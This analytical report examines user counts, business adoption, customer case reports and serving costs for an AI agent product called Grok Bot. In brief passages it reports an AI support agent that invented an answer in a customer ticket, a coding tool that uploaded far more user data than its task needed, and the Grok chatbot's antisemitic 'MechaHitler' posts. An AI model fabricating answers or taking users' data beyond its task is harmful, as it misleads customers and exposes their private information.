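"User" may also mean something different for the two products. Because Cursor meters Grok Bot, SuperGrok subscribers must use it through a linked Cursor account, according to a help-page change that Tech Dev Notes logged on 21 August. If SpaceX counts those accounts, someone who pays for both products and links them is one user, but someone with separate Cursor accounts for work and home is two.

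Comparing the shares of Grok and Grok Bot users who pay is no better. Osmonbekov calculated that 1.6% of Grok's users paid for it, against roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. Musk says nearly all of Grok Bot's users pay, but they must pay to keep using it once a trial ends. Grok's paying users chose to pay when they could have used a more limited version for free, and Grok Bot's users have never had that option.

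### A slide, a call and a filing

SpaceX is also more accountable for some of these numbers than for others. The London figure comes from a presentation whose exact wording is unknown, and it reached print through at least one intermediary. SpaceX had been a listed company since June, and US law forbids listed companies to mislead investors in any setting. But a speaker at an event can choose which figures to show, including one from a single favorable week.

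The October figure is stronger evidence. Shotwell gave it in her own name to analysts who could question her about it on the next call. An investor who sued over a false figure would generally have to show that she knew it was false or was reckless about it. That is hard to prove, but the risk of a suit still discourages false statements. However, transcripts of such calls can contain errors. On its transcript of the August call, SpaceX (2026) warned of possible "material errors, omissions, or inaccuracies" and told readers to consult the webcast and its official filings before making any investment decision. One misheard or missing word could change the meaning of a phrase as short as "paid weekly users".

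SpaceX took the greatest legal risk with the numbers in the share-sale filing, because a company that sells shares to the public in the United States is liable to buyers for a material error in that document, even an unintentional one. This is a good reason to trust the 117 million and the 1.9 million more than anything on a slide, although auditors examine the financial statements in such a filing and don't normally check how a company counts its users. The filing also came out two months before Grok Bot did, so its user counts are all for other products.

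## Measurements from outside SpaceX and user counts of rival agents

SpaceX supplied every count of Grok Bot's users discussed so far, and it benefits when those counts are high. Outside firms estimate use from web traffic, app downloads and payments on company cards. According to one set of estimates, Grok Bot's daily users rose from under 100,000 in early September to more than 600,000 on 26 October. That fits the growth SpaceX reported, but the press got the estimates third-hand, and some of the claims made about them are wrong.

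### How a traffic estimate works

Similarweb, an analytics company, sells estimates of how many people visit websites and use apps. Because it can't see most companies' own records, it collects data from partners and from a panel of people who have installed certain browser extensions and apps. Some site owners also share their exact traffic figures. Statistical models scale the panel up to the whole population, and the exact figures help correct the models.

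Small products are hard to measure with a panel. Suppose one internet user in 2,000 belonged to the panel. A product with 155,000 daily users would have about 78 of them in it, and chance alone could easily move the estimate by 22% either way, to between about 120,000 and 190,000. With 600,000 daily users, the margin would shrink to about 11%. But if the panel contains too few of the kind of people who use the product, the estimate will be wrong however many users the product has.

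The method is best suited to websites that people open in their own browsers. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Similarweb report on the whole generative AI market. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) covers Similarweb's estimates for claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot. These estimates show where visitors come from and how many are still visiting six months later. They don't measure Anthropic's API business, which sells access to Claude to other companies' software and brings in about 45% of Anthropic's revenue, because that software never visits the website.

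Outside trackers have a similar problem with Grok Bot. People use it through desktop and phone apps, often on an employer's computer, and many IT departments block the kind of extension that collects data for a panel. The Bots browse from a data centre, so panels don't record that activity. Someone who has a routine file their invoices may not open the app for days, and since 28 September people have been able to use a colleague's Team Bot from Slack without opening Grok Bot. All of this would make an outside estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, for example if the tracker counts a person's phone and laptop as two users.

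### From under 100,000 daily users to over 600,000

The fullest account of the daily figures is the IT Home post on iFeng about Tikr's 30 October article. The post cites "Similarweb and other third-party data" and market reports, so some of the numbers may not be Similarweb's. An Eastmoney story from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press gives the same first and last figures but names no measuring firm. No Similarweb publication of the figures has surfaced, and it is unclear whether they cover phones, desktop computers, the website or some combination.

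IT Home reports fewer than 100,000 daily users in early September, about 155,000 on 20 September and more than 600,000 on 26 October. Some of its claims about growth don't match these figures.

IT Home reports that Grok Bot's daily users grew more than sixfold in less than two months, which is correct if the period starts in early September. But IT Home also describes the period as the time since the product's release, and by 26 October Grok Bot had been out for 76 days, or two and a half months.

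IT Home also says that daily users nearly tripled in less than a month from 20 September, but the rise from 155,000 to 600,000 was almost fourfold and took 36 days. The claim would be about right for an earlier end date, since growth at a constant percentage rate would have brought the count to roughly 460,000 on 19 October. Tikr may have taken the claim from an older article and added a newer total.

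The last claim is that daily users rose for 16 days in a row, the longest run since launch, which is odd for a product people use at work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026), a note for the company-card firm Ramp, found that businesses' AI use holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends. Any 16-day run includes at least two Saturdays. Growth from 155,000 to 600,000 users in 36 days averages 3.8% a day, so even a 5% dip on a Saturday would normally have ended the run.

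The daily figures probably show no weekend dips because they are averages over several days. Many trackers publish seven-day averages to smooth out such dips. It is less likely that Grok Bot's users work through the weekend. If the run ended on 26 October, it started around the 11th, the day before The X Subscription went on sale, so the new plan may well have driven the increase.

The outside figures can also help with a question that SpaceX's counts left open, which is whether growth sped up after mid-September.

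| Period in 2026 | Outside estimates of daily users, growth per week | SpaceX's counts of weekly users, growth per week |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-September | At least 18% | 14% |
| Mid-September to October | 30%, up to 26 October | 24%, if the 800,000 was for 6 October |

Growth speeds up by a similar amount in both series. The periods don't line up exactly, and the second SpaceX count covers only paid users. Tikr's "market reports" might also include SpaceX's own numbers, so the two series may not be fully independent. Still, the similarity is the best outside evidence that demand for Grok Bot picked up in the autumn, and it makes it less likely that SpaceX reached 800,000 just by counting more loosely.

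### How many days a week people used it

Dividing the 155,000 daily users of 20 September by the 418,000 weekly users SpaceX gave in London gives a daily-to-weekly ratio of about 0.37.

This ratio measures how often people come back. It would be 1 if every weekly user opened the product every day, and one seventh, or 0.14, if each used it on only one day and those days were spread evenly. Multiplying the ratio by seven gives the average number of days per week that a weekly user was active, which here is 2.6. Someone who used Grok Bot every working day but not at weekends would be active for five days, a ratio of 0.71.

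An average of 2.6 days could mean that most users gave a Bot something to do two or three times a week, or that about a quarter used it every day and the rest tried it once. The second case would be much worse for SpaceX, because most of its users might never return.

The ratio is also rough because its two figures come from different organisations, which may not count the same people or the same kinds of activity. The figures are also dated a few days apart, and 20 September was a Sunday. The table shows how much these problems affect the ratio.

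| Assumption | Ratio | Days of use per week |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures are correct and comparable | 0.37 | 2.6 |
| Weekly users kept growing by 14% a week until 20 September | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| 155,000 is the count for that Sunday alone, and weekday use was twice weekend use | 0.64 | 4.4 |
| The tracker saw only half of the daily users | 0.74 | 5.2 |

The difference in dates hardly matters, but the Sunday could matter a lot. If the tracker published seven-day averages, as the 16-day run suggests, the averaging removes the Sunday effect and 0.37 is closer to the truth. The last row is only an example, because nobody outside Similarweb knows how much of Grok Bot's use its panel misses.

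Still, the daily estimate would have to be far too high for Grok Bot to be a product that people tried once and dropped. If the average user had been active on only one day, the true daily figure would be about 60,000, well under half of the estimate. Most of the likely errors would make the estimate too low.

The October figures are harder to compare because the count of 600,000 daily users is about three weeks newer than Osmonbekov's 800,000 paid weekly users, and the product was growing quickly. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.75, which would mean that people were using Grok Bot more than five days a week. If daily users grew steadily between 20 September and 26 October, there were about 283,000 of them on 6 October, and the ratio for that day is 0.35, almost the same as in September. Both the 6 October date and the steady growth are assumptions.

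Grok Bot had fewer than 100,000 daily users in early September, less than 27% of the 367,000 weekly users implied for the week before the London count. The ratio of daily to weekly users may therefore have risen during September, which would fit Musk's remark to analysts that people were using Grok Bot more per week. This is weak support, because a tracker's estimates of a new app are least reliable in its first weeks, when few panel members have it.

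### What companies paid for

Ramp provides cards and pays bills for businesses, so it can see which of its customers pay which AI companies. Its AI Index counts a business as an adopter if it paid any amount for an AI product that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In September, 55.9% of the businesses in the sample were adopters. The sample contains only Ramp's customers, so FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the result when it describes this as more than half of "all businesses".

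Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* puts the sample at more than 70,000 American businesses, and Benaich gives a later figure of over 85,000. The Ukrainian news story *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) notes that Ramp's card is popular in Silicon Valley, so the data lean towards technology companies and leave out large enterprises that manage spending through firms such as American Express.

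Far fewer of these businesses paid SpaceX's AI division than paid OpenAI or Anthropic. In June Osmonbekov reported that 3% paid xAI, Ramp's name for the division, while about 40% paid OpenAI and about 40% paid Anthropic. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, xAI's share rose by 0.94 percentage points to 4% in July, the last full month before Grok Bot came out. That was its fastest growth in a year. Anthropic's share was 43.5%.

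The July increase makes later data harder to interpret. Grok 4.5 came out that month, and businesses may have started paying for it to write code. If xAI's share kept rising in August and September, Grok Bot might be the cause, but so might Grok 4.5, which was already selling well.

Grok Bot also has no price of its own, so no payment record can show that a company bought it. Many businesses may have got it through Cursor team seats. Okta, which manages employees' logins for other companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor had each added more new accounts among its customers since May 2025 than any older software company. Ramp's data presumably records a business that gets Grok Bot through Cursor seats as a Cursor customer, so a company with thousands of seats could give Grok Bot to every employee without changing xAI's share. Employees who joined by invitation during the free fortnight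 wouldn't appear either, since nobody paid for them.

Ramp's sample is more useful for checking SpaceXAI's statement of 3 September that "thousands of organizations" had adopted Grok Bot. If 4% of 70,000 businesses were paying xAI in July, the sample alone included 2,800 xAI customers, not counting Cursor's customers or businesses that don't use Ramp. The statement is therefore easy to believe, although SpaceX may have counted any organisation where one employee had tried Grok Bot.

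*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that businesses' AI spending rose by only 1.65% between September and October. The outside estimates put growth in Grok Bot's daily users at about 30% a week, so Grok Bot wasn't simply growing along with the AI market.

But spending understates businesses' use of AI, because prices have been falling. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which covers August, put the effective price of a million tokens at $0.68, down 41% from its peak in March. At that price, a business with an unchanged budget could buy about 69% more tokens than in March.

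### Downloads, and the chatbot's decline

App trackers estimate downloads and use from app-store data and panels of phones. *SpaceX: Grok Bot startet durch* (Meyer, 2026) reports that one tracker, AppCurves, had recorded about 1.1 million downloads of Grok Bot from Google Play by 6 October. Meyer owns SpaceX shares and presents the number as proof that AI agents are catching on.

The total of 1.1 million Android downloads is limited evidence for 800,000 paid weekly users across all devices, because it is also compatible with far fewer. Anyone with an Android phone can download the app, including people who then discover that they need a subscription, and a download still counts after the owner deletes the app. The total is also cumulative, whereas a weekly count starts again every week. On the other hand, it leaves out iPhones and desktop computers, where Grok Bot started.

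Before Grok Bot came out, the trackers' main news about SpaceX's AI products was that the Grok chatbot was declining. The decline followed a first quarter in which the Grok app's daily use grew by 56% worldwide, according to an estimate by Apptopia, another tracker. In the United States, 36% of users stopped using the app during that quarter, down from 45% in the second quarter of 2025. Apptopia's figure for lost users measures use, so it doesn't show how many subscribers cancelled.

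Grok's downloads fell before its daily use did. Downloads peaked at 20 million in January, the month Grok began letting people digitally undress others in photos, and had fallen by more than half by May, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* cites Apptopia data from July showing that the app's daily users had dropped by 28% since April. Its market share fell from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June.

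SpaceX therefore launched Grok Bot while its best-known AI product, the Grok chatbot, was losing users. That makes it less likely that the agent's early growth came simply from a growing chatbot audience. However, only the minority of chatbot users who paid could get Grok Bot through a Grok plan. Those subscribers may have stayed while casual users left, and the app trackers' figures can't separate the two groups.

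### Muse, OpenAI and Anthropic

Muse, Meta's AI agent, is the closest rival with a published user count. It launched on 8 September, four weeks after Grok Bot. Eastmoney reported that Muse had passed 10 million users in the United States and Canada after about six weeks. Osmonbekov also says that Muse had attracted 10 million users since launch.

"Attracted since launch" seems to mean everyone who has ever tried Muse, including people who used it once and left. SpaceX's count of weekly users is stricter, but Muse's lead is so large that the difference in definitions probably doesn't change which agent is ahead. If Grok Bot kept growing by between 14% and 24% a week after early October, it had between 1.0 and 1.2 million paid weekly users on 20 October. Muse would have been ahead that week if one in eight of the people who had ever tried it used it that week.

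Muse grew far faster than Grok Bot in absolute numbers. It added an average of more than 1.6 million users a week in its first six weeks, about twice Grok Bot's paid weekly user count in early October. Meta could advertise Muse on Instagram and WhatsApp, which it owns, at almost no cost.

Grok Bot may still be doing better than Muse at getting people to pay. All 800,000 of its users were on paid plans, and neither Eastmoney nor Osmonbekov says how many of Muse's users pay, if any do. A free agent with 10 million users and a paid one with 800,000 could both succeed.

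Comparing Grok Bot with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic is harder, because the outside data on those companies mostly cover everything they sell. Ramp's index counts a business that pays for ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions as an OpenAI customer, even if none of its staff has ever used an agent. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* puts OpenAI at 39.5% of businesses and Anthropic at 42.4% a month before the July figures. These numbers measure how many companies already had a supplier that could sell them an agent, which is a real obstacle for SpaceX, but not how many people use one.

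| Product | Date in 2026 | Measure | Free or paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | Mid-September | 418,000 weekly users | Probably both | SpaceX, in Emarat Al Youm |
| Grok Bot | Early October | 800,000 weekly users | Paid | SpaceX, in Osmonbekov |
| Grok Bot | 20 September | About 155,000 daily users | Probably both | Similarweb and others, in iFeng |
| Grok Bot | 26 October | Over 600,000 daily users | Probably both | Similarweb and others, in iFeng |
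| Grok Bot | By 6 October | About 1.1 million Android downloads | Any | AppCurves, in Meyer |
| Muse | About 20 October | Over 10 million users since launch | Not given | Eastmoney |
| All xAI products | July | 4% of businesses in the sample | Paid | Ramp |
| All OpenAI products | July | Almost 40% of businesses in the sample | Paid | Ramp, in Сизов |
| All Anthropic products | July | 43.5% of businesses in the sample | Paid | Ramp |

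The three July rows are the most comparable because Ramp applied the same rule to the same businesses in the same month, but they describe whole companies before Grok Bot existed. The two daily figures are comparable if they came from the same tracker. SpaceX's two weekly counts give only a lower limit on growth. The Muse row supports only a rough ranking. A count of Muse's weekly users would allow a much better comparison, especially if Meta also said how many of them pay.

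## Reports of use: companies, SpaceX's own support desk and reviewers

The user counts suggest that many people came back to Grok Bot, but they don't show what those people used it for or how well it worked. The evidence on those questions is mostly companies' own accounts and a few reviews. The most detailed case comes from SpaceX's AI division, which used Grok Bot to answer its own customers.

### The support desk

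When Cursor joined the division on 14 August, the two companies' support teams merged and had many more products to cover. They also expected a surge of questions about Grok Bot. In a September post, SpaceXSI described how the merged team used the new agent to handle this demand.

The team began by connecting Grok Bot to Plain, the software that holds customers' tickets (requests for help), and to Linear, which tracks problems with the products. Grok Bot had to handle each ticket as if it were its own, but it could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change. This let staff check, before any customer could be affected, whether it had understood the problem and chosen a sensible next step.

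Suppose a customer complains that she has paid twice. Grok Bot might note that she has two subscriptions under different email addresses and propose refunding one. If it has misread her account, a support engineer sees an incorrect note, but she doesn't lose a subscription she wanted.

As the results improved, the team started recording and evaluating the steps of every run, which let staff find the step where something went wrong and correct it. *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) reports that Grok Bot's role later grew well beyond internal notes, and that by October a "Support Bot" was handling communication with customers.

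The same team built two more Bots to handle product failures that many customers report at once. IncidentWatch looks for sudden rises in similar tickets and alerts staff. After the problem is fixed, IncidentSweep finds the affected tickets and closes them in a batch once a person has approved it. On 18 September it cleared 204 tickets in about ten minutes. Previously, staff would have spent hours replying one by one, or sent a bulk message with much less control over who received it.

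If those ten minutes included the engineer's review, the review took about three seconds per ticket. The engineer probably checked the list and the reply without reading each customer's message. That may be good enough when 204 people have the same problem, but most support work is more varied.

SpaceXSI reports that tickets across the support desk as a whole rose by 175%. It says the team hired nobody new, but "might have hired 200 additional people" without Grok Bot. It also says resolving a ticket cost as little as $0.20 to $0.30, compared with a flat $1 to $4 for traditional AI support tools.

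### How much the support figures prove

SpaceX's AI division sells Grok Bot and also uses it on its own support desk. It wants other companies to buy the product for their support desks, and it chose which results to publish. Its support staff work for the same company as the product's developers, so they can probably get faults fixed faster than other customers can.

The figure of 200 hires is a guess about what would have happened without Grok Bot. If a support desk hired in proportion to its tickets, a 175% increase in tickets would require 175% more staff, so 200 extra people would mean an existing team of about 114. If the team was much smaller, the guess is too high. Instead of hiring, the company could also have bought a rival AI tool or let customers wait longer.

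The lack of new hires is less impressive if the numbers date from 22 September, the date on the post. The teams had been merged for less than six weeks by then, and few companies could recruit and train 200 people that quickly. It is also unclear whether the 175% increase is relative to both teams' earlier tickets or only one team's. If only one team's, some of the extra tickets came from the merger, and so did the staff who already handled them.

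The quoted cost of "as low as" $0.20 to $0.30 describes the best results, not the average. It also appears to cover only Grok Bot usage, at a price that SpaceX sets and could change. Someone still has to check the work, and the table shows how quickly that adds to the cost, assuming $0.25 of usage per ticket and staff who cost $40 an hour.

| Staff time per ticket | Cost of staff time | Total cost per ticket |
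|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.25 |
| 30 seconds | $0.33 | $0.58 |
| 1 minute | $0.67 | $0.92 |
| 3 minutes | $2.00 | $2.25 |
| 5 minutes | $3.33 | $3.58 |

Including one minute of checking, Grok Bot costs about as much as the cheapest rival tools, assuming those need no checking. It probably saves the most on approved batches, because one review covers hundreds of tickets.

Ticket numbers, hiring and cost also don't measure quality. A support desk can resolve a ticket cheaply by sending a wrong answer and closing it. Better measures would be how often customers wrote back about the same problem and how satisfied they were before and after the change. The team evaluated every run, so it should have some data on how often Grok Bot was right.

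eesel's *Grok Bot explained* describes an AI agent on a live support desk that found nothing in the help articles and made up an answer in a real customer's ticket. eesel sells a rival support tool, so it benefits from such warnings, and the agent in the story wasn't Grok Bot. But the risk is real for any system built on a language model. eesel now tries its agents on old tickets before they deal with customers. It points out that a test run in Grok Bot does real work, which is a good reason to start with internal notes, as SpaceX's team did.

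Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, also uses AI for customer support, but through a different product, Grok Voice, which talks to customers by phone. The numbers in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale* (2026) are therefore not evidence about Grok Bot.

### Other teams and the named customers

SpaceX's AI division has published similar reports from other departments. *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how salespeople first built their own Bots to research customer accounts and prepare for meetings. The department then combined the best ones into three shared Bots. One researches customers and keeps their records up to date, another prepares quotes and order forms, and the third helps to review contracts with unusual terms.

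The accounting team makes a more modest claim than the support desk. Bains and colleagues say that their Bots let them handle more work "without increasing headcount at the same rate", which implies that the team may still be growing. This is easier to believe than 200 avoided hires but vaguer, since it would be true even if the team's work had doubled and its headcount had grown by 90%.

As for customers outside the company, SpaceXAI wrote in its enterprise announcement that teams at firms such as Legora, Supermicro and ServiceTitan used Grok Bot every day and that "the heaviest use is outside engineering". The announcement gives examples by department:

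- **Sales:** Bots watch webinars and podcasts featuring people at target companies, then draft messages to them for a salesperson to review in the morning.
- **Recruiting:** A Bot looks for candidates overnight and prepares a shortlist. It also texts candidates good luck before an interview and submits scorecards afterwards, based on recordings of the day's calls.
- **Marketing:** After a webinar, a Bot collects the audience's questions and sends them to the right salespeople with draft replies.
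- **Finance:** A purchasing Bot monitors spending and contract renewals, and has "surfaced tens of thousands of dollars in savings".
- **Engineering:** Bots check proposed code changes for bugs and security problems, and audit the code overnight.

SpaceXAI doesn't link any of these examples to Legora, Supermicro or ServiceTitan, so the examples don't show how those companies use Grok Bot. The savings are also weaker evidence than they look, because a Bot can "surface" a saving by pointing out an unused subscription, even if nobody cancels it. The recruiting example deserves more caution than the others because a scorecard can affect whether someone gets a job.

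The claim about engineering is plausible, because programmers already had Cursor and several other coding agents and so had less need for a new one, while a recruiter or a purchasing manager may never have had an agent. But SpaceXAI doesn't say whether "heaviest" means the most people, the most Bots or the most computing, which matters because a few overnight code audits might use more computing than a hundred sales drafts.

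All of this is the seller's description of its customers. A signed account from one of the three companies, stating how many staff were involved and what they stopped doing by hand, would be better evidence. Some outsiders publish instructions for similar jobs. ChatPRD's *Create the Support Bot* offers a downloadable skill for a support desk that handles refunds with an approval step. Such instructions are a sign of interest, but they don't show how many companies follow them or how well they work for those companies.

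### What reviewers tried

InfoQ (2026) reported in August that early discussion of Grok Bot focused on handing it complete tasks instead of individual steps. The reviewers who used it mostly tried tasks of that kind.

In *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, McAteer (2026) describes using Grok Bot for about five days on a Cursor Pro+ account. He had one Bot read his posts on X and write him a daily news brief. Another logged in to Freshdesk, his employer's support software, and checked for new tickets every fifteen minutes. He connected his work and personal calendars to see the whole day in one place. He also built an "Agentic Engineer" Bot that passes programming jobs to other companies' tools, sending design work to Claude Code and debugging to OpenAI's Codex.

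He was most impressed by how little setup this took. To connect a service, he only had to find it in a list and log in. He compared Grok Bot to a new MacBook. He compared OpenClaw, an agent platform that people run on computers they choose themselves, to Linux, because it offers more freedom but takes more work. He also liked not having to track how much of a conversation the model could still hold, as he does with coding agents. But he found that Grok Bot still sounded like a language model, and he warned readers about the shared computer.

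Five days is long enough to judge setup but not reliability. If a support desk gets ten tickets a day and a Bot mishandles one in 200, the Bot has a 78% chance of making no mistakes in five days.

A reviewer at the digital agency Mostly Serious ran most of the day's work through a single "Chief of Staff" Bot and found this less tiring than switching between dozens of conversations. The reviewer had used the same arrangement in Codex, but often had to give explicit instructions there and in Claude Code to bring in other agents. In the reviewer's experience, Grok Bot's main Bot handed work off at the right times without being told. The reviewer also thought agents could catch one another's mistakes before the user saw them. That is plausible, but agents that run on similar models may make the same mistakes.

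*A deep dive into Grok Bot* (Copes, 2026) is more of a guide than a test, and it shows how much detail a careful user gives a Bot. Copes set up one called Blog Pulse to review his website every day. The Bot must confirm that the scheduled post went live, compare the day's visitors with the previous week's average and check that the latest site update worked. It must also link each claim to a source, list whatever it couldn't check and get approval before publishing or sending anything. Copes advises starting with one narrow job like this, and expects a "General Assistant" told to help with anything to struggle. He also noticed people reaching usage limits sooner than they expected.

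eesel's *Grok Bot review*, from launch week, relied on the documentation, the marketing and early reports from paying customers rather than on much use of the product. It said so, and warned that nobody could have had a month of experience by then. It judged that four of the ten features it assessed worked as promised, three were partly there and three were missing.

Most of these reviewers were also unusually good at working with agents. McAteer and the Mostly Serious reviewer had both used Codex, and they knew how to divide up a job and describe it precisely. A typical office worker may get worse results, although easy setup probably matters more to them than to an expert. The beta the reviewers tried is also out of date if version 1.0 is much more reliable in the browser, as SpaceXSI says.

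### People who won't use it

Some people stayed away because of the company behind Grok Bot. Tsai, a Mac developer, wrote in September that he didn't trust xAI or Meta with his data. He had done little with agents, so he wasn't judging how well Grok Bot works. He hoped that Google might offer something more trustworthy, but guessed that most people would "throw caution to the wind in order to get results".

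Tsai also quoted Dare Obasanjo, who called Grok Bot "a real dilemma". He wrote that people whose opinions on technology he respected were praising it, and that it seemed to have made agents like OpenClaw usable for the general public, but "as a point of principle I don't use MechaHitler". The Grok chatbot called itself MechaHitler in July 2025 during a series of antisemitic posts on X, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Better data protection might win over Tsai but not Obasanjo, who objected to the company's record.

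Neither of them mentioned a more recent reason to worry about data. In July 2026 a test of Grok Build, the company's coding tool, found that it had uploaded about 26,000 times as much data as its task needed (5.1 gigabytes instead of 192 kilobytes). Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded until then, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Grok Build is a separate product, but trust matters even more for Grok Bot, because people sign it in to their email, calendars and company accounts.

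Two bloggers can't show how common this reluctance is, and user counts leave out everyone who refused. Distrust may also affect sales to individuals more than sales to companies, because an employee who would never choose Grok Bot at home may have to use it at work if their employer adopts it.

### What a controlled comparison would add

The case reports show that Grok Bot can do some useful jobs, because one real example is enough to establish that. They can't show how often it succeeds, since people are more likely to write about a Bot that worked than one they gave up on. They also can't show how much of the benefit came from Grok Bot, because the support team merged, reorganised and adopted the agent at the same time.

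SpaceX could answer much of this with a trial on its own support desk. It could randomly send half of the incoming tickets to Grok Bot, with the usual human checks, and the other half to staff using another AI tool, then compare the total cost, how long customers waited and how often they had to write again. The assignment has to be random because staff would otherwise tend to give the Bot the easy tickets. If 80% of customers were satisfied with one method and 85% with the other, about 900 tickets in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The desk could collect that many quickly, since one incident can leave hundreds or thousands of customers waiting.

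Office work is harder to test because the jobs vary so much, but a large company could still run a trial. During the free fortnight in September, for example, an Enterprise customer could have invited a random half of each department to use Grok Bot and compared the two groups' work a month later.

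## What Grok Bot costs to run, from financial disclosures and subscribers' accounts

Every job a Bot does costs SpaceX money, but most subscribers pay the same price however many jobs they assign. On 1 November Musk wrote on X that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". SpaceX has not published Grok Bot's serving costs or its revenue. Plan prices, subscribers' complaints and the results of the whole AI division suggest that the company was probably losing money on heavy users, and that Grok Bot was still too small to hurt its finances much.

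### Why an agent costs more than a chatbot

A chatbot's model typically reads a simple question once and writes one answer. An agent's model has to reread the instructions and all the earlier results after every action, so it reads more text with each step.

The prices that SpaceX's AI division charges outside developers give a rough idea of the difference. *Grok Pricing 2026* (Leviim, 2026) lists Grok 4.7 at $2 per million tokens read, $6 per million written, and $0.50 per million for text the system has recently read and stored. At those rates, a chatbot reply that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost about 0.7 cents.

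Suppose an agent takes ten steps to file an invoice. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and messages. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens, and the text it must read at the next step grows by 4,000. By the end it has read 280,000 tokens, mostly text it had already read. Even with the discount for stored text, the job costs about 24 cents, or 34 times as much as the chatbot's reply.

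Those are selling prices, and SpaceX presumably pays less to run its own models. But the example leaves out the second model that checks each action, the cloud computer, and any outside models, which SpaceX has to pay another company to use. In Cursor, subscribers to the new plans pay separately for outside models, but Grok Bot's work draws on the weekly allowance, so SpaceX appears to absorb the cost of outside models itself.

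A Bot can also run up costs while its owner is doing something else. The Bot that McAteer set to look for support tickets every fifteen minutes would make 672 checks a week from a single instruction, more than most people would type to a chatbot in that time. At one cent per check, that would cost $6.72 a week.

### Heavy users on a flat price

A $30 monthly plan brings in about $6.92 a week ($360 a year divided by 52). If a typical task cost SpaceX $0.25, in the middle of the range its support desk gave for its cheapest tickets, 28 tasks a week, or four a day, would use up that revenue.

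| Tasks per week | Cost at $0.25 each | Left over from $6.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.25 | $5.67 |
| 28 | $7.00 | –$0.08 |
| 100 | $25.00 | –$18.08 |

The loss on one subscriber who runs 100 tasks would cancel out the surplus from three subscribers who run five each. A flat price can still cover costs if there are enough light users, but they have the least reason to keep paying. If they cancel first, the average cost of serving the remaining subscribers rises.

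On the October earnings call Musk told analysts, "We're seeing users use it more per week, not use it less." That is evidence that people found Grok Bot useful, but it is also a problem for a product with a flat price. Osmonbekov points out that subscribers who use it more often raise SpaceX's costs without necessarily paying more. In the example above, a subscriber who went from 20 tasks a week to 30 would turn a surplus of $1.92 into a loss of $0.58.

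SpaceX's rivals have the same difficulty. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) cites a June analysis which found that a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription, used to its limit, could provide work worth $14,000 at OpenAI's prices for developers. OpenAI's actual cost would be lower, and few subscribers use their full allowance. But because the developer price is seventy times the subscription price, a small number of very heavy users can still add a lot to OpenAI's costs.

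### Prices, allowances and top-ups

At launch, the cheapest way to get Grok Bot was a Cursor Teams Premium seat at $120 a month, and Cursor Ultra cost an individual $200, according to eesel's *Grok Bot pricing 2026*. Those plans included a weekly amount of use, and Constellation Research reported that SpaceX billed by the token for any use beyond that. By 12 October, when The X Subscription went on sale, a new customer could get Grok Bot for $30.

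| Plan | Monthly price | Usage compared with Plus | Usage per dollar compared with Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus (no Grok Bot) | $8 | 1x | 0.9x |
| Premium | $30 | 4x | 1x |
| Super | $100 | 15x | 1.1x |
| Ultra | $200 | 50x | 1.9x |

Less than three weeks before Musk called the cost unsustainable, SpaceXSI advertised more usage per dollar on each new tier than on the comparable old plan. It also said Premium had the benefits of three subscriptions that used to cost $90 together.

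The allowance resets every week. Leviim notes that the company publishes only the multiples in the table, not the allowance's size, so outsiders can't work out how many jobs a Premium subscriber gets. A subscriber who runs out can wait for the reset or pay for more. On The X Subscription, subscribers pay for extra work with prepaid credit, at a higher price per action than the included work. Subscribers on the older Cursor plans can turn on extra billing up to a monthly limit, although Cursor warns that a Bot can exceed that limit to finish a job it has already started.

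SpaceX charges for each additional job through top-ups, which largely prevents losses from very heavy users. It can still lose money on the work included in a plan, and it may lose the most on Ultra, the most expensive one. If Premium's full allowance cost SpaceX exactly the $6.92 a week that the plan brings in, Ultra's would cost $86.54 and bring in $46.15, a loss of about $40 a week on every subscriber who used the full allowance.

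### The allowances that ran out early

Over the weekend of 31 October, subscribers began to complain that their weekly allowance had disappeared. Some said their meter went from 50% to 100% while they were not using Grok Bot, according to *Grok Bot暗暗砍额度* (2026), a story on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi relaying TechCrunch's reporting. TechSpot quotes one user whose meter went from 56% to 100% in an hour and another who thought the cap had been halved. A third calculated that Grok Bot had become about three times more expensive.

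Musk made his remark about costs in reply to a user who had used up their allowance four days early and wanted a reset. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'* quotes the user as writing, "Normally I don't even reach 100%." Musk answered within 23 minutes, according to the Korean news site Wikitree (2026).

The press disagreed about what Musk had admitted. TechRadar wrote that he had deliberately limited users' allowances, and Zhidongxi took his reply as confirmation that nothing had malfunctioned. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) noted that he hadn't clarified whether the cause was lower limits, a change in accounting or a display error.

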